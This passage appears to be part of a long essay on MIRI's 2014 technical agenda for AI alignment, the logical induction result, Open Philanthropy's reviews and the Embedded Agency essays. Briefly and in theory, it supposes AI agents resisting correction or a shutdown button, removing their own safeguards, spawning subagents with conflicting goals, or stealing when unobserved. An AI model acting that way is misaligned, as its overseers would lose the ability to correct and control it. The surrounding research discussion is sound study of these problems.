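The retitled edition of the agenda contains fourteen statements headed "Technical problem". The first two concern how an agent models the world. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction for an observer that receives bits from an environment one at a time and guesses the next. The observer considers every environment that a computer could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and is scored on its predictions. Naturalized induction is the corresponding task for an agent that is part of the environment. Soares and Fallenstein ask what that task is, which environments contain the agent, how to rank them by simplicity, and how to score the agent.

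Ontology identification is a problem that arises when an agent's goal and its world model use different concepts. Suppose people want an agent to make diamond, which they define as an arrangement of atoms. If the agent's best model of the world is a program that simulates quantum physics, the program may contain nothing that is obviously an atom. Somebody then has to determine which parts of the program count as diamond.

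Two problems come from decision theory. One is to find a theory of counterfactuals that would always identify the best action available to an agent, even though the agent's code already determines what it will do. The other is the logical counterfactuals problem, which is to work out what else would be different if the code produced a different action. When a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, supposing that one cooperates means supposing that the other does too. But Soares and Fallenstein point out that it is much less clear what to suppose about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or that makes the same choice only 98 per cent of the time.

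Two more problems concern logical uncertainty. A reasoner may know exactly how a complicated machine works without having calculated which of its two chutes a ball will come out of. It has to consider both outcomes, although one is an "impossible possibility" that contradicts what it knows. The impossible possibilities problem is how a reasoner with limited powers of deduction can approximate a probability distribution over complete theories of logic, which settle every statement as true or false. The logical priors problem is how to find suitable probabilities to start from.

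An agent that builds a smarter successor cannot check beforehand what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. Reliable reasoning about such a successor is called Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The Löbian obstacle arises when the agents rely on formal proofs. The first agent would like to argue that its own reasoning is sound, that its successor reasons in a similar way, and that the successor is therefore sound too. This argument fails because Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The problem is to find another way for the agent to become very confident in its successor.

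The next three problems deal with human error. A corrigible agent reasons as though it might be incomplete or flawed in dangerous ways, so it does not resist when people correct it. The corrigibility problem is to work out how such an agent would reason. The utility indifference problem is narrower. A utility function gives every outcome a score, and the problem is to find out whether one can make an agent change its preferences on demand without giving it an incentive to cause or prevent the change. For example, such an agent might shut down when somebody presses a button, but not try to influence whether anyone presses it.

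Domesticity means getting an agent to have little impact on the world. It is hard to specify because the agent's own memory is a physical object, and because restricting the agent to its own hardware might not confine it. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm that had to make an oscillator instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

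The remaining problems are about learning what people value. An agent that sees many scenes of happy people labelled "good" might conclude that people want mechanical dolls with happy faces. With ambiguity identification, it would be able to notice that its examples never distinguish people from dolls, and could then ask. Multi-level world-models would be built from sense data in a form that makes ontology identification possible. Operator modeling means representing a person with a model that can be made as accurate as one likes and from which the agent can extract the person's preferences.

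| Problem | Kind | What the solver would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalized induction | Definition | What the task itself is |
| Ontology identification | Definition | When a translation between concepts is correct |
| Theory of counterfactuals | Definition | What makes an available action the best |
| Logical counterfactuals | Definition | What a satisfactory formalisation would be |
| Impossible possibilities | Construction | How good the approximation must be at each stage |
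| Logical priors | Definition | Which properties make a prior satisfactory |
| Vingean reflection | Definition | What counts as reliable reasoning |
| Löbian obstacle | Construction | How much confidence is enough |
| Corrigibility | Definition | What corrigible reasoning is |
| Utility indifference | Construction | Which formal model of the agent to use |
| Domesticity | Definition | What counts as a low impact |
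| Multi-level world-models | Definition | What ontology identification needs |
| Ambiguity identification | Construction | What counts as a separate dimension of the data |
| Operator modeling | Definition | What a real person's preferences are |

Sorted this way, ten of the fourteen are definition problems, four are construction problems, and none is a proof problem. The wording partly hides this, because only naturalized induction opens with "What, formally, is", while seven of the problems are phrased as requests for a method of doing something. The solver still has to work out what it should mean for these methods to be "reliable", "safe" or "satisfactory".

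Somebody else might reasonably classify two or three of them differently. Operator modeling, for example, seems closer to a definition problem than a construction problem, even though it has two explicit requirements, because neither requirement means much until somebody explains how to find the preferences of a person who does not consistently maximise anything. Of the construction problems, utility indifference is the closest to well posed. Once somebody chooses a mathematical model of the agent and the button, a stranger could check whether a proposed utility function gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

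A fifteenth statement, headed "Philosophical problem", asks what one ought to do when uncertain what one ought to do. Soares and Fallenstein set it apart because they thought such questions still belonged mostly to philosophy. Yet a stranger would find the correct account of low impact about as hard to recognise as the correct account of moral uncertainty. The label "technical" seems to describe the form they hoped the answers would take.

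This is a weak criticism of the agenda as research, because Soares and Fallenstein said plainly that they were looking for the right questions and that several ideas had resisted formal treatment. It matters more for readers who wanted to use the agenda as a problem list. A logician who worked alone for a year on the Löbian obstacle would at least know which theorem blocked progress, but someone who spent the year on domesticity might produce a precise definition of impact and find that nobody could tell them whether it was the right one.

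### Logical priors, half solved before anyone listed them

The logical priors problem is a clearer example of a precise question and a vague one stated as a single problem. A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner holds before it gets more evidence. A logical prior assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, and the evidence consists of proofs and calculations.

It is natural to begin with coherence, the usual rules of probability applied to logic. As Yuan sets them out, a coherent assignment P has these properties:

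- A trivially true statement has probability 1.
- If two statements are logically equivalent, they have the same probability.
- For any statements A and B, P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

These rules demand too much of a real reasoner. Every provable statement is equivalent to a trivially true one, so a coherent reasoner gives all of them probability 1, including those whose proofs nobody has found. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

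Researchers therefore separated the ideal prior, which could be coherent, from the rough version that a real reasoner would start with and refine as it had more time to calculate. A prior is computably approximable if a program can print a sequence of estimates for each statement that converges to the probability the prior assigns it, even if nobody can tell how close the estimates are at any point. Even the ideal reasoner would remain uncertain about some statements, because Gödel proved that the usual axioms of arithmetic leave some undecided.

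In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) tried to determine which ideal would be best. They began with an informal list of desired properties, including that the probabilities should agree with what the reasoner already knows, reduce to ordinary deduction when everything is certain, and allow the reasoner to confirm a general law by seeing instances of it. They then translated the list into technical requirements and proved that probabilities meeting all of them exist.

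The requirement about general laws goes back to the logician Haim Gaifman. It says that the probability of a general statement is the limit of the probabilities of its instances taken together:

P(every x has property A) = limit, as n grows, of P(0, 1, 2, …, n all have property A)

Suppose the general statement has some probability g greater than zero. After the reasoner has confirmed the cases up to n, the statement's probability rises to g divided by P(0, 1, …, n all have A). The divisor approaches g as n grows, so the statement's probability approaches 1. This would not work if g were zero, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Hutter and colleagues therefore also required positive probabilities for statements that might be true. Requiring this for every logically possible statement would contradict Gaifman's condition, so they used a weaker requirement.

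Such a prior would be of little use to a real reasoner unless a program could approximate it, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can. They considered reasoners that become certain of a true general law after seeing enough examples. Given some plausible coherence properties, a computable reasoner of this kind will eventually give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true statements. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), Sawin and Demski wrote up the result after a MIRI workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released it in December 2014.

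A simpler argument shows why a program cannot meet every requirement. Suppose a prior is coherent, satisfies Gaifman's condition and gives the axioms of arithmetic probability 1. A Π1 statement has the form "every x has property A", where a computer can check A for any one number. If the statement is true, the axioms prove each instance, so the instances up to any n together have probability 1. By Gaifman's condition, the general statement then has probability 1 too.

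A Π2 statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that B". If it is true, a search will eventually find a suitable y for each x, so arithmetic again proves every instance and the whole statement has probability 1. If it is false, some particular x has no suitable y. That every y fails for this x is a true Π1 statement, so it has probability 1 and the original statement has probability 0. The prior is therefore correct about every Π2 statement, and a program whose estimates converged to the prior would converge to the truth about all of them. By a standard theorem, no program can do this.

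This part of the problem was a well-posed proof problem. Its terms were defined, its answer was a theorem, and anyone who knew enough logic could check that answer without asking what MIRI had wanted. The answer came more than a year before MIRI published the agenda. By then the logical priors problem consisted largely of what the theorem had not settled. Soares and Fallenstein mention both the desirable prior and the impossibility result, then say it is not yet clear which properties of a logical prior are desirable or which are possible.

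The theorem shows that researchers have to give something up but leaves the choice open. One option is to give up computability. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities*, an online essay, defends priors like that of Hutter and colleagues on the grounds that some desirable properties may require uncomputability. Demski had made the opposite choice in 2012 with a coherent prior that a program can approximate, as *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* notes.

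Demski's prior uses a random process that picks a statement, with shorter ones more likely, and accepts it as true. The process then keeps picking statements indefinitely, skipping any that contradict or follow from those already accepted. A statement's probability is the chance that it is eventually accepted or follows from accepted statements. Someone who knew only the published requirements might have thought this solved the problem, or at least most of it.

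Participants at the December 2013 workshop discussed a flaw in Demski's process that Paul Christiano had first pointed out. Hahn describes the case of 10¹⁰⁰ logically unrelated statements, of which exactly 90 per cent are true. A sensible reasoner would give each one a probability of about 0.9. Demski's process in effect tosses a fair coin for every statement it reaches, so about half of them come out false. After roughly a fifth of the statements, it has reached the 10 per cent limit on false ones, and the rest must be true. It tends to reach statements with short descriptions first, so it gives these a probability of about 0.5, although the length of a statement has nothing to do with whether it is true.

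The participants listed four properties that a good prior should have. It should be computable and quick to update, it should behave well as the reasoner considers more statements, and it should not give a tiny probability to anything that might be true. It should also respect statistics, which Demski's prior does not. Hahn reports that this last property was subtle and that most of the discussion was about how to formalise it. The participants could all see that 0.5 was wrong in the example, but they could not yet state the general rule it broke.

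Someone working alone from the agenda would have struggled to take part in this. To see that Demski's prior was unsatisfactory, you had to think of the right example and agree that the result was absurd. A reader could learn one such example from Hahn's three-page note, but only after somebody had thought of it.

Even readers who knew the subject disagreed about the requirements. MIRI's supporting paper on the topic, *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, also discusses what a prior should be like. When MIRI announced it online, one reader objected to judging the prior by itself and thought that most of the requirements should apply to the whole algorithm for assigning probabilities. The reply accepted much of this, described the requirements as a "litmus test" for whether an idea was worth looking into, and predicted that researchers would have to develop the ideal prior and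 the approximation together. Such a test helps a researcher choose what to try next, but passing it does not mean that the problem is solved.

The list of requirements kept growing. In the 2016 paper that introduced the logical induction criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen from the literature, some of them decades old. They were not sure that all of these were desirable. One is that a good reasoner who knows something also knows that she knows it, and they questioned whether this should always hold and where the regress would stop. They also noted that no algorithm could meet all seventeen requirements, because no computable method can both be coherent in the limit and satisfy Gaifman's condition. They wrote of the field in general that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution."

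Small differences between requirements mattered a lot. Hutter and colleagues could satisfy one version of the rule about positive probabilities but not a slightly stronger one, and their full list of requirements became impossible to satisfy once somebody added that a program should be able to approximate the answer. Hadamard's condition about small changes guards against this problem. A newcomer who slightly misjudged what MIRI wanted might have spent months looking for something that could not exist, or found something nobody needed.

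Researchers did extract precise questions from the vague one. Another post in the *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* series defined a class of programs called uniformly coherent logical predictors, proved that any such program yields a coherent prior that a computer can approximate, and asked an exact question about them. A note on the post now marks the problem as no longer open. An outsider could have answered that question alone, but only after someone who knew the field had decided that uniform coherence was worth asking for.

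## What became of the 2014 problems

Researchers made their clearest progress on logical uncertainty. In September 2016, less than two years after MIRI published the agenda, Garrabrant and four colleagues released logical induction, a precise standard for reasoning about unproved mathematics, along with a program that meets it. All five either worked for MIRI at the time or joined soon after.

### Two methods that would not combine

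In the spring of 2016, Garrabrant and several colleagues released two papers on the subject. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method that respects logical relationships between statements. For example, if a reasoner knows that two claims can't both be true, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, even when nobody knows which claim is true. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gave a method that respects observed patterns. Someone who has seen many digits of π should consider a distant digit equally likely to be a 5 or a 3, even without a proof of how often each digit appears.

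In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) wrote that neither method was particularly interesting on its own, but that he was interested in how the simplest way to get one method's ability seemed incompatible with the simplest way to get the other's. According to MIRI's newsletter (2016), the two papers split logical uncertainty into two subproblems. Attempts to combine the advantages of both then led to logical induction. In an online question session that MIRI (2016) held in October, a colleague said the idea had come to Garrabrant while he was walking to work.

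### A market in mathematical statements

Imagine a market where people can buy and sell shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.3. Every day a theorem prover outputs new proofs, and the market sets a new price for each statement.

The traders are computer programs. Each day, a trader uses the prices to compute how many shares of each statement to buy or sell. It can follow any strategy that meets two conditions. Its running time on day n must grow no faster than some fixed power of n, which is what "efficiently computable" means here, and its orders must not jump when a price changes slightly.

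Suppose a share in statement A costs 30 cents and a share in "not A" costs 60 cents. A trader who buys one of each pays 90 cents and will receive $1 whichever statement is true. If the market kept offering such prices, the trader could earn 10 cents a day forever without risk. Reasonable prices for A and "not A" must therefore eventually add up to $1, which is one of the logical relationships that *Inductive Coherence* covered.

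Another trader might look for patterns. For example, in a series of statements of the form "this distant digit of π is a 7", a tenth might be true, with no fast program able to predict which. If the shares kept costing 5 cents, the trader could profit in the long run by buying a few of each. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents, even before anyone has calculated the digits. MIRI summed this up by saying the method "outpaces deduction".

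To turn these examples into a definition, we need to say what a trader has won or lost while many statements are still undecided. The proofs announced so far rule out some ways of assigning true and false to the statements and leave others open. Under any assignment that remains open, a day's trades are worth:

gain = sum over all statements of (shares bought) × (truth value − price)

The truth value is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and a sale counts as a negative purchase. Adding up the daily results gives the trader's total under each open assignment. A trader exploits the market if these totals never fall below some fixed loss but eventually rise above every limit. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. A trader who risks $10 and ends up with $1,000 has not exploited the market, because exploitation requires unlimited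 profit from a limited risk.

Philosophers had long used bets to test whether a person's probabilities make sense. The new standard also limits how much computation the bettor can do, so it doesn't require the reasoner to know every logical consequence of its beliefs.

It is not obvious that any program can set such prices, since the trades depend on the prices and the prices have to withstand all the trades. Garrabrant and colleagues' program imitates more and more of the possible traders as the days pass, limits how much each can lose, and merges them into one large trader. It then looks for prices at which the merged trader can't gain. Such prices exist because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that a rule that raises the price of whatever the trader wants to buy, and lowers the price of whatever it wants to sell, will leave some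 set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only statements that already cost $1 and sells only statements that cost nothing, so it gains nothing whatever turns out to be true.

The program can only approximate these prices, but it can keep the merged trader's possible gain on day n below 1/2ⁿ dollars, so the merged trader gains at most $1 in total. None of the original traders can make unlimited profit, because then the merged trader could too.

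This program is far too slow to use. An outside reviewer had already complained about the running time of the method in *Inductive Coherence*, and Soares replied that nobody could compute the existing ideal methods at all, so even a hopelessly slow program was progress. The criterion also describes only how prices behave in the long run and gives almost no information about how good they are on a particular day. One of Open Philanthropy's advisors had raised a similar objection to *Inductive Coherence*, arguing that what mattered was whether a fixed system behaves reasonably. Soares agreed that this was worth studying, but thought that other machine-learning researchers were well placed to do it and that MIRI would add less there.

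### Finding the question

The 2014 problems about logical uncertainty did not mention a market, traders or a limit on a bettor's computing power. Someone who had only the agenda would have had to invent the logical induction criterion before trying to meet it. Once the criterion existed, the remaining problem was to construct an algorithm that met it, and a good theoretical computer scientist who had never spoken to MIRI could have checked the answer.

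Jessica Taylor, one of the five researchers, described the work similarly in MIRI's question session. She said they began with a vague problem, turned some of their thoughts into formal requirements, proved that some combinations were possible and others impossible, and eventually found a way to satisfy many of the requirements at once. The agenda was useful for showing people where to look, but it omitted the step that turned out to matter most.

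In the same session Soares recalled that a year earlier he had named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. They were:

- reasoning well, in the long run, under logical uncertainty
- finding the best available decision
- learning about an environment from inside it
- working out what an agent's goals refer to in a realistic model of the world
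- reasoning about smarter reasoners.

Soares thought logical induction was serious progress on "two (maybe three)" of these problems. The first is clearly one. Reasoning about smarter reasoners is plausibly another, because Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor learns to trust its own later, better-informed prices. Soares was MIRI's director and a co-author of both the agenda and the new paper, so his count is not an independent judgement. He was more modest in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), where he wrote that logical inductors gave "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics.

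### Who did the work

Soares was the only author of the logical induction paper who had also written the agenda. Garrabrant, Taylor and Andrew Critch joined MIRI in 2015. The remaining author, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, collaborated on the paper before joining MIRI full time, according to a copy of a staff biography on The Org.

According to MIRI's staff page, Garrabrant had a doctorate in mathematics from the University of California, Los Angeles, where he applied theoretical computer science to counting combinatorial objects. He became a full-time researcher at MIRI in December 2015 (MIRI 2015) and had the central result within about nine months. He also had colleagues working on the same question. One of his 2016 papers on logical uncertainty has six co-authors, including Demski, who had been working on logical priors since 2012.

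Vanessa Kosoy, who then published as Vadim Kosoy, came closer to working from text alone. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she says she had a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a long career in software, mostly in computer vision. She happened on papers about mathematical models of general AI, began reading work by MIRI and contributors to the online forum LessWrong, and posted her own ideas there in her free time. She was then invited to workshops, and MIRI eventually offered to pay her. Kosoy has said that MIRI funded her but did not employ her, and that she had no access to its internal work. By 2015 she had drafted *Optimal Predictors*, a theory of how to approximate answers that would take too much computation to find exactly, and MIRI counted it among its best recent results.

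Kosoy's case is good evidence that a capable person can learn enough from public writing to start original research in this field. It is weaker evidence that a list of problems can substitute for supervision, because she read widely, chose her own approach (which later became a research agenda), and had met MIRI's researchers by the time most people heard of her work.

Other recruits had spent time with the group before it hired them. Taylor had worked with MIRI in her spare time for months, according to MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015). Marcello Herreshoff, whom MIRI hired along with Sam Eisenstat, had attended its first research workshop (MIRI, 2017). By 2018, MIRI was advising people who wanted agent foundations jobs to discuss the problems online or in local groups, because it generally hired people it had got to know that way or through visits and events (MIRI, 2018).

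It is hard to judge how well outsiders did with the agenda, because readers who did well soon stopped being outsiders, and nobody seems to have counted those who tried a problem and gave up.

People outside MIRI took up some of the problems about human error. During the 2016 question session, a MIRI employee mentioned work on corrigibility by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the AI company DeepMind, and interest in corrigibility and value learning in Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The agenda may have given these groups questions, but it did not have to substitute for supervision because they were established and had senior people of their own.

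### A solution nobody else could read

"Tiling agents" was an older name for much of what the agenda called Vingean reflection. A property tiles if an agent that has it would preserve it when modifying itself or building a successor. Researchers want safety properties to tile because otherwise an agent might remove its own safeguards. The Löbian obstacle makes this difficult for agents that rely on formal proofs.

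In his 2018 update, Soares wrote that he had "stumbled across" a solution to the original version of this problem while working mainly on something else. In a footnote, he promised a paper soon, "Or, at least, eventually", and explained that he was not putting much time into writing papers. MIRI's fundraising post that November also listed his tiling paper as forthcoming, but it does not seem to have appeared. Part of the reason may be MIRI's policy, also announced in the update, of keeping new research private by default.

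Six years later, Demski gave an overview of the subject in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) and did not mention a solution by Soares. He credited Eisenstat with a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction, and said there were many more unpublished results and ideas. He knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and still did. He offered to mentor newcomers through a part-time programme and noted that nobody was paying him for it.

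A logician who relied on the 2014 agenda and took up the Löbian obstacle in 2019 could not have found out whether they were repeating Soares's work, and might have been working on a version of the problem that experts no longer cared much about. In the comments on his post, Demski said that he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem because results about probabilities looked strong enough and needed less suspicious-looking solutions. A supervisor could have told them both things in a sentence. An author can also update a list, but somebody has to keep doing it, and MIRI's own categories were changing. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) put logical uncertainty, naturalized induction, multi-level world-models and part of the problem of ontology under a single heading.

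### Open Philanthropy's review

The reviews that Soares was answering came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which tried in 2016 to find out how good MIRI's research was. It examined five papers or results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered among its best:

1. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, about letting a proof-checking system reason about its own proofs
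2. Kosoy's unfinished *Optimal Predictors*
3. *Inductive Coherence*
4. *Asymptotic Convergence*
5. logical induction, which nobody had yet written up.

Open Philanthropy asked that the selection favour newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its advisors, might have helped write.

Two of four technical advisors (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the first four papers in detail. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had asked to keep its logical induction work confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, heard it presented and reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda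 and its relevance to safety, and talked with MIRI's staff many times. The advisors and Open Philanthropy's staff then met for a day.

The funder concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisors thought the total output was about what one could expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over the course of 1-3 years". They specified "unsupervised" because they thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive.

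Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000. Its reasons for making the grant included doubt about its own assessment, MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem, the value of having people with unusual views in the field, and the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

### What supervision might have changed

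The comparison with a graduate student is unusually relevant to problem lists because expert advisors were directly considering how much supervision matters in agent foundations. But they were estimating how an imaginary student would have done. No group of supervised researchers worked on the same problems, and the advisors gave no figure for how much more such a group would have produced. They also doubted that the problems were worth solving, which may have affected how impressive they found the solutions.

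The four written papers had seven authors, most of whom worked at MIRI or regularly with its staff. If their output still looked unsupervised, talking to colleagues apparently didn't provide everything an experienced supervisor would. Someone with only the agenda would have had even less help.

Individual reviews show more clearly what was missing. One reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* found gaps in the main proof and thought existing work on learning from delayed feedback would have been enough for the paper. Soares answered that the differences from standard work were deliberate, but conceded that the notation was stranger than it needed to be, since "we aren't natives to this subfield". Taylor published clarifications to the proof. A supervisor specialising in that kind of learning theory could probably have prevented much of this trouble in an afternoon.

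A reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* had a more basic complaint, which appears in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The theorems seemed correct, but the reviewer did not see why the paper's requirements were the "right" ones. The reviewer, an expert with a strong interest in how reasoners cope with limited computation, knew enough to check the proofs but not to recognise the definition as progress.

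### Whether the verdict was fair

Before the reviews came in, Soares sent Open Philanthropy his predictions of how the outside reviewers would judge each paper. He warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers.

| Paper | "Good" | "Meh" | "Bad" | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was much impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | One could not confirm the proof, the other thought it added very little |
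| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | An important milestone |

Soares was broadly right about the first three and too pessimistic about the last. That paper's outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. Soares had also written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers called the *Asymptotic Convergence* result incorrect, and one nearly did.

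MIRI had argued in advance that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. If that is true, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the research, though the argument is also convenient for MIRI. One sceptic found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since the process included people who had worked with MIRI before and 100 hours of Dewey's time.

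Soares objected more specifically that *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* mattered mainly because their methods conflicted, a conflict that a reviewer who saw only one of the papers could easily miss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had also warned that the field's best ideas would have simple cores that looked obvious afterwards. He thought the main benefit came from "posing understandable problems crisply enough so that people can see they are open".

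A donor to MIRI made a similar case and called the graduate student comparison unfair. The donor knew the mathematics doctoral students at Oxford and thought the work might match that of the most talented among them, a higher standard than the wording suggested. In the donor's view, much of the achievement was in stating the problems technically, after which they were sometimes easy to solve. The donor also objected to the point about supervision, because people can work much faster in an established field than in one that lacks foundations, but thought a supervisor might have helped MIRI write more clearly.

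This is a good objection to judging the papers by how difficult their proofs are, but it doesn't help the case for lists much. If most of the work is making a vague problem precise, a list of vague problems leaves that work to its readers.

Soares also took some of the blame. In MIRI's question session he said he had overestimated how many concepts he and Open Philanthropy shared, and had lost a lot of time by assuming his explanations were clearer than they were. Unlike someone reading the agenda at home, Dewey could ask questions, and he had 100 hours to do it, but there were still misunderstandings.

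### The 2017 grant and the prizes

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $1.25 million a year for three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a highly regarded machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone as qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

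On balance, the funder was still sceptical after hearing its advisors' opinions, but it had become more convinced that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. The grant therefore doesn't show that the 2016 verdict was wrong about the other papers, though it does show how much can depend on finding the right judge. An established organisation with a finished theorem needed months and a well-connected funder to find one, and an unknown person with a promising definition would probably have had a harder time.

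MIRI had also considered paying outsiders to solve problems. In 2016, it told Open Philanthropy that once it had a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, it would put any further money into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety. It hoped to spend $5 million on the prizes, about two and a half times its annual budget at the time.

A prize of that size could have attracted experienced mathematicians who needed no supervision, and it would have given entrants a reason to finish and publish their work. But the organisers would have had to say beforehand what counted as winning. In 2014 nobody could have written fair prize terms for a satisfactory logical prior. By autumn 2016 someone could have written them for logical induction in a paragraph, but Garrabrant and his colleagues had already solved that problem.

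## The Embedded Agency sequence: describing confusions instead of setting problems

In October and November 2018, after logical induction, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency*, a sequence of illustrated essays. The essays mostly describe what Demski and Garrabrant did not understand about agents that are part of their world, instead of trying to make the rest of MIRI's agenda precise enough for a prize. They also released a longer text and, in early 2019, a lightly rewritten paper. They substantially revised every version in August 2020, according to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page, which also has a reading list for each topic.

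### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) begins with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, so he can work out what any series of button presses would do and choose the best one. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

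Researchers have a good theory of agents like Alexei. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. Like Solomonoff's ideal predictor, it gives simpler programs more weight (2^(−ℓ) for a program of length ℓ bits). It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could run, and no computer can run AIXI, so none of those environments can contain it.

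Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant sort her difficulties into four areas:

- **Decision theory** is about how to compare actions when the agent will take only one of them and may be able to work out which.
- **Embedded world-models** are models of a world too large for the agent to represent fully. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts with complete hypotheses and rules out the wrong ones, but Emmy can't store even one complete hypothesis.
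- **Robust delegation** means building, or becoming, a more intelligent successor that still pursues the original goals.
- **Subsystem alignment** means keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. An agent that wants to save the world might create a helper that only wants to make money, and the helper might propose plans that destroy the world to make more of it.

### The agent that takes five dollars

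The best-known puzzle in the sequence concerns an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. The agent knows its own program and the world's. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The agent receives whichever amount it takes.

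This looks safe, but the agent takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is true as well, because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true, and the agent does not take the $10.
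3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this itself.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. P therefore has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking it would pay nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects the $10. Searching longer doesn't help, because it makes the agent certain to find the proof.

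"Embedded Agency" also explains why some obvious repairs fail. An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has to divide zero by zero to evaluate an action it is sure it won't take. Adding a little doubt avoids this, but can produce absurd expectations. For example, an agent might be sure that it always turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It then expects that turning right would mean it had gone insane, so it turns left.

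Another repair makes the agent occasionally try every action, at moments it can't predict. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its program. The agent might profit from a single unpredictable theft, because the interviewer could not foresee it or might not think it worth punishing. But if the agent concluded that stealing is profitable, it would not get the job. A newcomer would normally learn from a supervisor why attempts like this one fail.

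### What changed from the 2014 agenda

Demski and Garrabrant describe their topics as "largely a refactoring" of the agenda's problems, which they rearranged around one question.

| Area | Problems from the 2014 agenda | Topics without their own problem in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Theory of counterfactuals, logical counterfactuals | How to plan for every situation in advance without knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs |
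| Embedded world-models | Naturalized induction, ontology identification, multi-level world-models, impossible possibilities, logical priors | How to reason about the number of copies of oneself |
| Robust delegation | Vingean reflection, Löbian obstacle, corrigibility, learning what people value | Why a measure stops tracking a goal once somebody optimises for it |
| Subsystem alignment | None | How to search for solutions without creating agents that have other goals |

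Domesticity, the problem of getting an agent to have little impact, is missing from the sequence's lists of open problems.

The new presentation gives strangers something to test ideas against. The agenda's goal was a theory of counterfactuals that always identifies the best available action, and readers could interpret that in many ways. Now anyone can see that a theory is wrong if it recommends the $5. But passing this test proves little, because forced exploration will often lead an agent to the $10 and still fails in the security guard example. As with logical priors, each good example adds a requirement, and nobody knows when the list is complete.

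The agenda made requests, though vague ones, whereas Embedded Agency describes confusions. Someone who finishes the part on robust delegation will understand why trusting a smarter successor is hard, but not what they should try to produce. In the terms used earlier, the sequence consists almost entirely of definition problems, and it often doesn't specify which definition is missing.

### Puzzles without a direct line to safety

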